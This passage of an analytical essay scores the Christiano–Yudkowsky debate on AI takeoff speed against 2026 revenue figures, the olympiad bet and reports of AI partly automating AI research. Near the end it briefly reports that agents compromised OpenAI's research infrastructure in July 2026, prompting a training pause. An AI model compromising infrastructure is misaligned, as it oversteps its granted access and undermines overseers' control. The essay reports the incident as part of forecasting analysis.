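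| World output grows by 10% in a year | Christiano thought it very likely before the end; Yudkowsky thought it unlikely | Not reached |
| World output doubles in four years | Christiano's main test; Yudkowsky was confident it would not happen | Not reached |

The first row contradicts the popular version of the discontinuity view, in which AI has no impact before the jump. It only partly contradicts Yudkowsky, who had allowed for an industry of this size but had in mind AI companions. Customers instead buy general models that write code and do office work. Businesses that pay more than $100,000 a year for these models evidently disagree with his 2021 opinion that a system that works 99% of the time is almost worthless.

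Christiano's general view did better than his 2021 forecast for coding tools, which was also far too low. The forecast implied sales of at most about $160 million a year by 2026. If only 1% of the two companies' sales came from coding, their coding sales would be eight times that amount.

The second row depends on what counts as a project. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter alone, so it must be spending more than $55 billion this year. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than building AGI, so the company passes Yudkowsky's mark only if "project" is read generously.

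The last three rows contain the forecasts on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most, and none of those thresholds has been reached. Yudkowsky would have counted 10% growth in the world economy over a full year as evidence for Christiano, but American growth was only 4.3% in a strong quarter. Neither man said that any of these things would happen by 2026, so their absence does not yet favour Yudkowsky.

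### Christiano's formula with the new figures

Christiano's 2023 rule multiplies the odds in favour of the gradualist view by 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R), where R is annual AI revenue in dollars. Revenue passed $10 billion in 2025, about when he expected, and has since grown more than tenfold. At the run rates of $131 billion, log₁₀ R is 11.12, so the factor is 6 / 1.88, or 3.2.

| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Christiano's range, $10 million to $10 trillion | Upper end raised to $100 trillion | Only the shift since 2023, from $1 billion |
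|---|---|---|---|
| $107 billion (third-quarter sales times four) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| $131 billion (reported run rates) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| $151 billion (partner sales counted in full for both) | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The accounting dispute that sent AI stocks down makes almost no difference here. Doubling the middle figure to allow for Google and other developers would raise its first factor only to 3.8. The last column is the fairest, because Christiano published the rule before anyone knew these results. By that rule, someone who in 2023 was 90% sure of a sudden jump should now be about 81% sure.

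The evidence counts much less against someone who tied the jump to the passage of time. Only about three years have passed since 2023, so if they thought then that the jump was equally likely at any time in the next twenty years, the odds shift against the discontinuity view by a factor of only 1.18. There is modest evidence against both versions of the view, and its strength depends mostly on what the believer expected before the boom.

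None of this counts against people who expect no takeoff at all. The sceptic who mocked the extrapolation of Anthropic's revenue also argued that useful but limited AI could earn this much, or that investors had inflated a bubble. A profitable industry that levels off would contradict the expectations of both Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### The olympiad bet

The best-documented wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about mathematics. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in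 one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. The model did not solve the sixth problem, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

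Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had calculated beforehand that Yudkowsky would gain one "bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. One commenter thought these factors were too large for a question that neither had spent more than a few hours on, and suggested 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

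But he also wrote that he expected losing to change his own opinions more. He thought he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. His reason for the first change was that an early gold medal would suggest takeoff was "limited by sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than by slow, smooth improvement from larger models, in which case progress can jump when somebody makes the effort.

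He also listed reasons for caution. Few people had worked on automated proofs, so the bet couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was no clear trend to extrapolate. Proving theorems also had little economic importance, so the bet couldn't test whether companies would invest heavily before a takeoff. He and Yudkowsky had looked for disagreements that bore more directly on these questions but could not settle on one.

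The way the medal was won further weakens the case for a jump. Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before the gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 result revealed little new. Two months before the contest, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and older models had come close. That looks like fast but fairly continuous progress, and it came from large general models in what was by then a very crowded field.

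Christiano commented again in 2025, before the contest, on the Manifold forecasting question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In 2021 he had at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he revised that view within the week after looking at past problems. He called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had expected the main risk to his side of the bet to be a traditional theorem prover in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

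That comment and his later concession are his latest statements on the bet, and he doesn't mention in either one the 50% he had said he might adopt. By 2023 he had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, to 40–50% for other reasons, so it would be a mistake to add the whole change on top of that.

### Capable AI in an ordinary economy

The revenue test is whether AI has earned more than the discontinuity view led people to expect. In a 2026 online discussion, a critic of gradualism asked instead whether AI has changed the economy less than gradualists should have expected, given what it can do. He thought someone from 2021 who was shown the coding agents of 2026, and told that any business could rent them at a reasonable price, would be astonished at how little had changed. He counted this in favor of Yudkowsky's view that life will look normal to most people until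 it changes suddenly.

One person replied that the effects were not small. He estimated that AI companies' revenue already equaled about 0.4% of US GDP, and it was at least tripling each year. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied much less revenue, while Christiano might have guessed somewhat too high if someone had told him how capable the models would be and how recently they had become so.

The critic answered that 0.4% of GDP is a lot in absolute terms but little for such capable systems. He argued that if forecasters in 2021 had known that Yudkowsky would win the olympiad bet, and that the winning model would be a general one useful for much besides mathematics, they would have expected to know by now whether world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. That question is still open, which he found surprising.

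This is a good argument against a gradualist who expects useful AI to spread almost as fast as developers build it. It is weaker against Christiano. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave only a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, so the absence of such growth by 2026 should not surprise him.

Christiano thought an early olympiad medal and early explosive growth were both unlikely. The medal came without the growth, so ability has run further ahead of economic effect than he seems to have expected. It is hard to say how far this should move the odds on a hard takeoff, because nobody wrote down in advance how much growth should accompany a given level of ability. The closest thing on record is Christiano's remark that losing the bet might multiply his odds by 2.3. His revenue rule has shifted the odds by a similar factor, 2.1,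 in the other direction since 2023.

The two shifts concern different things, so they do not simply cancel out. Revenue counts against a world in which AI earns little until it suddenly takes over, while early ability alongside ordinary economic growth counts against one in which each improvement in AI soon transforms the economy. Both kinds of evidence favour a third possibility, in which AI improves gradually and earns a great deal while total output stays near its trend until late. A reader of an earlier version of the critic's argument likewise thought that flat output was a reason to move from expecting a gradual takeoff with large economic effects to expecting a gradual takeoff without them, but not a reason to expect a jump in ability.

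Yudkowsky still deserves credit for the forecast about output, but his reasoning has held up less well. He expected little effect partly because he thought models of this kind were shallow, but one of them has since reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. He also expected regulators to limit AI's effect, but its effect on finished products has been small even in software, where regulators seldom interfere.

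The defender of Christiano's record said Christiano had expected AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before any AI could easily take over the world. The defender now thought this unlikely and believed Christiano agreed, but he cited no statement from Christiano saying so. He thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion a year before that point, which would be closer, in orders of magnitude, to Christiano's forecast than to Yudkowsky's.

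Whether $1 trillion would be proportionally closer to Christiano's $10 trillion than to Yudkowsky's forecast depends on which figure one assigns to Yudkowsky. If his view implied about $10 billion, $1 trillion is a factor of 100 from his figure and a factor of ten from Christiano's. If it implied $100 billion, the size of the companion industry he allowed for, $1 trillion is a factor of ten from both. Today's $131 billion is much closer to $100 billion than to $10 trillion, but the comparison can't be scored until AI that could take over exists.

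In another exchange in 2026, two writers disagreed about whether takeoff had already begun. The first argued that because world output had not doubled in four years, or even visibly sped up, no one had yet had a chance to learn whether takeoff would be slow. The second replied that AI was already amplifying programming and mathematics, so takeoff was under way. The first answered that, if so, takeoff was fast by Christiano's standard, because he had expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Anyone who believes the most powerful AI is only a year or two away has to accept something like this conclusion, though gradualists who think it is further off do not.

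Christiano's simple model from 2023, which adds AI output to a fixed amount of human output, can be used to estimate when the world economy would first double in a single year. Revenue of $131 billion is about 0.12% of a world output of roughly $111 trillion. If revenue measures AI output and triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins around the start of 2033. This just about meets his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. But the leading companies' revenue has more than quadrupled in 2026. If AI output grows 4.3-fold every year, the one-year doubling begins near the end of 2030, and output will have risen by only 43% in the four years before it, which makes the takeoff fast by the same definition.

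The revenue growth that supports Christiano under one of his tests would therefore make him fail the other if it continued. It probably won't continue at that pace, and a dollar of AI revenue is not always a dollar of new output. In the model, AI would add about two percentage points to world growth in 2028 if revenue kept growing at the 2026 pace, or in 2029 if revenue only tripled each year. Economists would almost certainly notice an effect of that size if it lasted, so growth in those years would be the next useful observation.

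## 2024 to 2026: AI that partly automates AI research

Growth figures may not distinguish the two views until 2028 or later, but AI research offers an earlier test. At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research on its own successors, while people still set the goals and judge the results. People who ask why useful AI has brought no takeoff usually picture AI that earns money without improving itself, which no longer describes these companies. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both said beforehand how long this stage of partial automation might last.

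### Mediocre before great

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that they disagreed about the word "before". He said Christiano needed it to mean something like five years, but the sentence would be equally true if it meant five days. As a rough comparison, he noted that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time for evolution. For AI, he put the mediocre stage a month before the great one, "or possibly an hour", and thought it made little difference which.

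In the published debate that followed between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research as a whole. The speed might double again after another six months, and then after three. He later spoke of doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. He argued that if one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first.

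Yudkowsky asked whether a single slow gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, would stop the prediction from coming true. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with all the bottlenecks that occur in practice, so his prediction would be wrong if those bottlenecks always prevented a doubling. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

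Their two pictures are closer than they sound. In the pile analogy, AI's help multiplies human progress by 1/(1−k). Suppose k rises evenly from 0 to 1 over two years:

| Months from the start | k | Speed of research | Time until the speed doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 18 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 months |
| 21 | 0.875 | 8 | 6 weeks |

By Christiano's numbers, his gradual takeoff is fast near the end. Research speed first doubles only a year before the threshold, and a month before it, research goes 24 times as fast as people could manage alone. Anyone who calls that "mediocre" can also accept Yudkowsky's month. So the two men disagree about whether k rises over a year or more or jumps past 1 in a single step, and neither said how much help counts as mediocre.

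### Help, speed and a closed loop

AI can help a researcher finish a task sooner without making the field move faster. An agent may write the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, but the researcher may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

Faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because some of that progress comes from more computing power. If half of AI's improvement comes from better methods and half from more computing power, doubling the pace of work on methods makes AI improve only one and a half times as fast. Christiano's forecast was about the pace of the whole field.

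The loop closes when AI chooses the research, carries it out and builds its successor without waiting for people. A field could move ten times as fast while the loop is still open, but its progress would soon stop if the people stopped working. Progress could also be slow after the loop closes, if the AI had few computers for experiments.

### What AI does inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output, and a person had stepped in at least once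 in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents thus succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may reflect better delegation.

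The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 46% figure does not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and have to deal with the failures.

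In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If they consider that an even trade, they believe 60 people with agents achieve as much as 100 without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate of the speedup is a guess, and it leaves out the limits set by computing power.

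At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, measured by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

Whether AI can supply ideas and not just labour matters more for fully automating AI research. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised its agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

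### Whether AI is improving faster

The most direct evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

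METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

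METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its staff were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but they thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the 80% estimate is.

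These figures allow a rough version of Yudkowsky's 2008 test, which asked how much Intel's progress would slow without newer computers. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, removing it would cut Anthropic's progress from 1.9 times its earlier pace to about 1.2 times, a fall of nearly 40%. That is a large effect for a helpful tool, but well short of the tremendous effect he had in mind.

Anthropic treats a twofold speedup in its research as important. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models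 of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the field as a whole rather than one company, and it is a candidate for the vertical axis that Yudkowsky asked about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places easy and hard benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years. One purpose of the method was to detect a sudden acceleration caused by automated AI research.

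The index shows an earlier acceleration that had little to do with AI doing AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Evidently, human researchers can nearly double the pace with a new method, so treating every acceleration as a sign of self-improvement would have dated the start of self-improvement two years too early.

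The best score rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a rise of 20 points, or 1.4 times the earlier pace. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4. Given Epoch's margin of error on the first score alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6. The field has probably sped up again, but it has not reached the doubling in Christiano's forecast.

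An index of this kind could also fail to show the jump. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the decisive technology might bring no big gain on existing tasks at first and improve much faster on tasks that few people were watching.

Some forecasters who expected research to speed up dramatically had overestimated how much AI was already contributing. Two of them, who wrote *AI 2027*, explained in the comments on a Second Thoughts article that their scenario was behind schedule on this measure because they had since lowered their estimate of AI's contribution in early 2025. From that point, the contribution had grown at about the rate they expected.

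### Whether the clock has started

How long the mediocre stage has lasted depends on where it began:

| Possible start of the mediocre stage | Observed by | Time elapsed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 23% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | March 2026 | Eight to nine months |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work | August 2026 | Three to four months |
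| Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before | October 2026 | One to two months |
| The whole field moves twice as fast | Not yet | None |

By either of the first two definitions, the stage has already lasted longer than Yudkowsky's month. If the stage lasted one month on average and was equally likely to end at any moment, the chance of it lasting at least nine months would be about 1 in 8,000. Someone who believes the stage is that short should therefore conclude that today's AI hasn't entered it.

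Even if the believer draws that conclusion, the evidence counts against their theory, by an amount that depends on the chance they would have given beforehand that AI like today's belonged to the final month. If they would have said 50%, the evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 2 towards a gradualist who expected a long stage. The factor is 10 if they would have said 90%, and only 1.1 if they would have said 10%. Waiting until the stage has lasted a year or more barely changes these figures. More capable AI help would change them, because a believer who watched AI double the speed of the whole field for a year could hardly maintain that this had never sounded like mediocre self-improvement.

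The reply is that AI assistance below the threshold doesn't begin a takeoff. Yudkowsky's remarks from 2021 give this some support. His sketch of a takeoff started with an AI at DeepMind that was "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs", and he did not say how long that would go on before its successor began working on itself. He also said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world, though he didn't want to be definite before he understood what Christiano meant. Both remarks are compatible with agents that finish 46% of some short tasks, but they would not be compatible with AI doing nearly all the research for years.

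He also said it would not be surprising if the decisive prototype appeared before anyone had automated large parts of AI research, because earlier versions weren't useful for that or big companies hadn't adopted them. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic find earlier versions useful and rely on them every day. This counts only slightly against his view, because he called a prototype arriving first unsurprising rather than likely. A factor between 1.1 and 2 against his view seems fair for the evidence so far.

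This stage has already lasted long enough for people to respond to its risks. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. People could have done little of this if the stage had lasted only an hour. But time alone doesn't guarantee restraint. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power within a week.

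### What each side expects next

If successive doublings of speed take 12, 6 and 3 months, a field moving at 1.4 times its old pace is about seven months into the first doubling. It would reach twice the old pace around April 2027, four times around October 2027 and eight times in early 2028. Christiano mentioned these intervals in passing and gave no dates, so a missed date would not refute him. But he can be held to the pattern that each doubling should take roughly half as long as the one before. If the field doubled its speed and then stayed there for a year or two, that would count against both his forecast and the one-month interval.

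The companies' plans are consistent with continued acceleration. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

Someone who expects a leap past the threshold should expect the pace of AI research to stay within a few times the old pace, then rise enormously within weeks. Six months at four times the old pace, with people still in charge, would be hard to reconcile with that view. It would also count against Byrnes's forecast that language models will level off as assistants.

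If the speed-up stalls instead, that would support Byrnes's view over Christiano's. It would also support people who expect no takeoff, who can argue that large experiments need scarce computing power and that faster coding doesn't produce better ideas. A stall would not show whether Byrnes or the people who expect no takeoff were right.

The article in Second Thoughts argued that forecasters who expect an explosion and those who expect something messier make similar predictions for the period before AI becomes far more general. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that plenty of evidence would arrive before then, but he worried that people would not change their minds unless it was conclusive. The intervals between doublings are the kind of evidence he meant, provided that the companies keep publishing the figures, as OpenAI has said it will.
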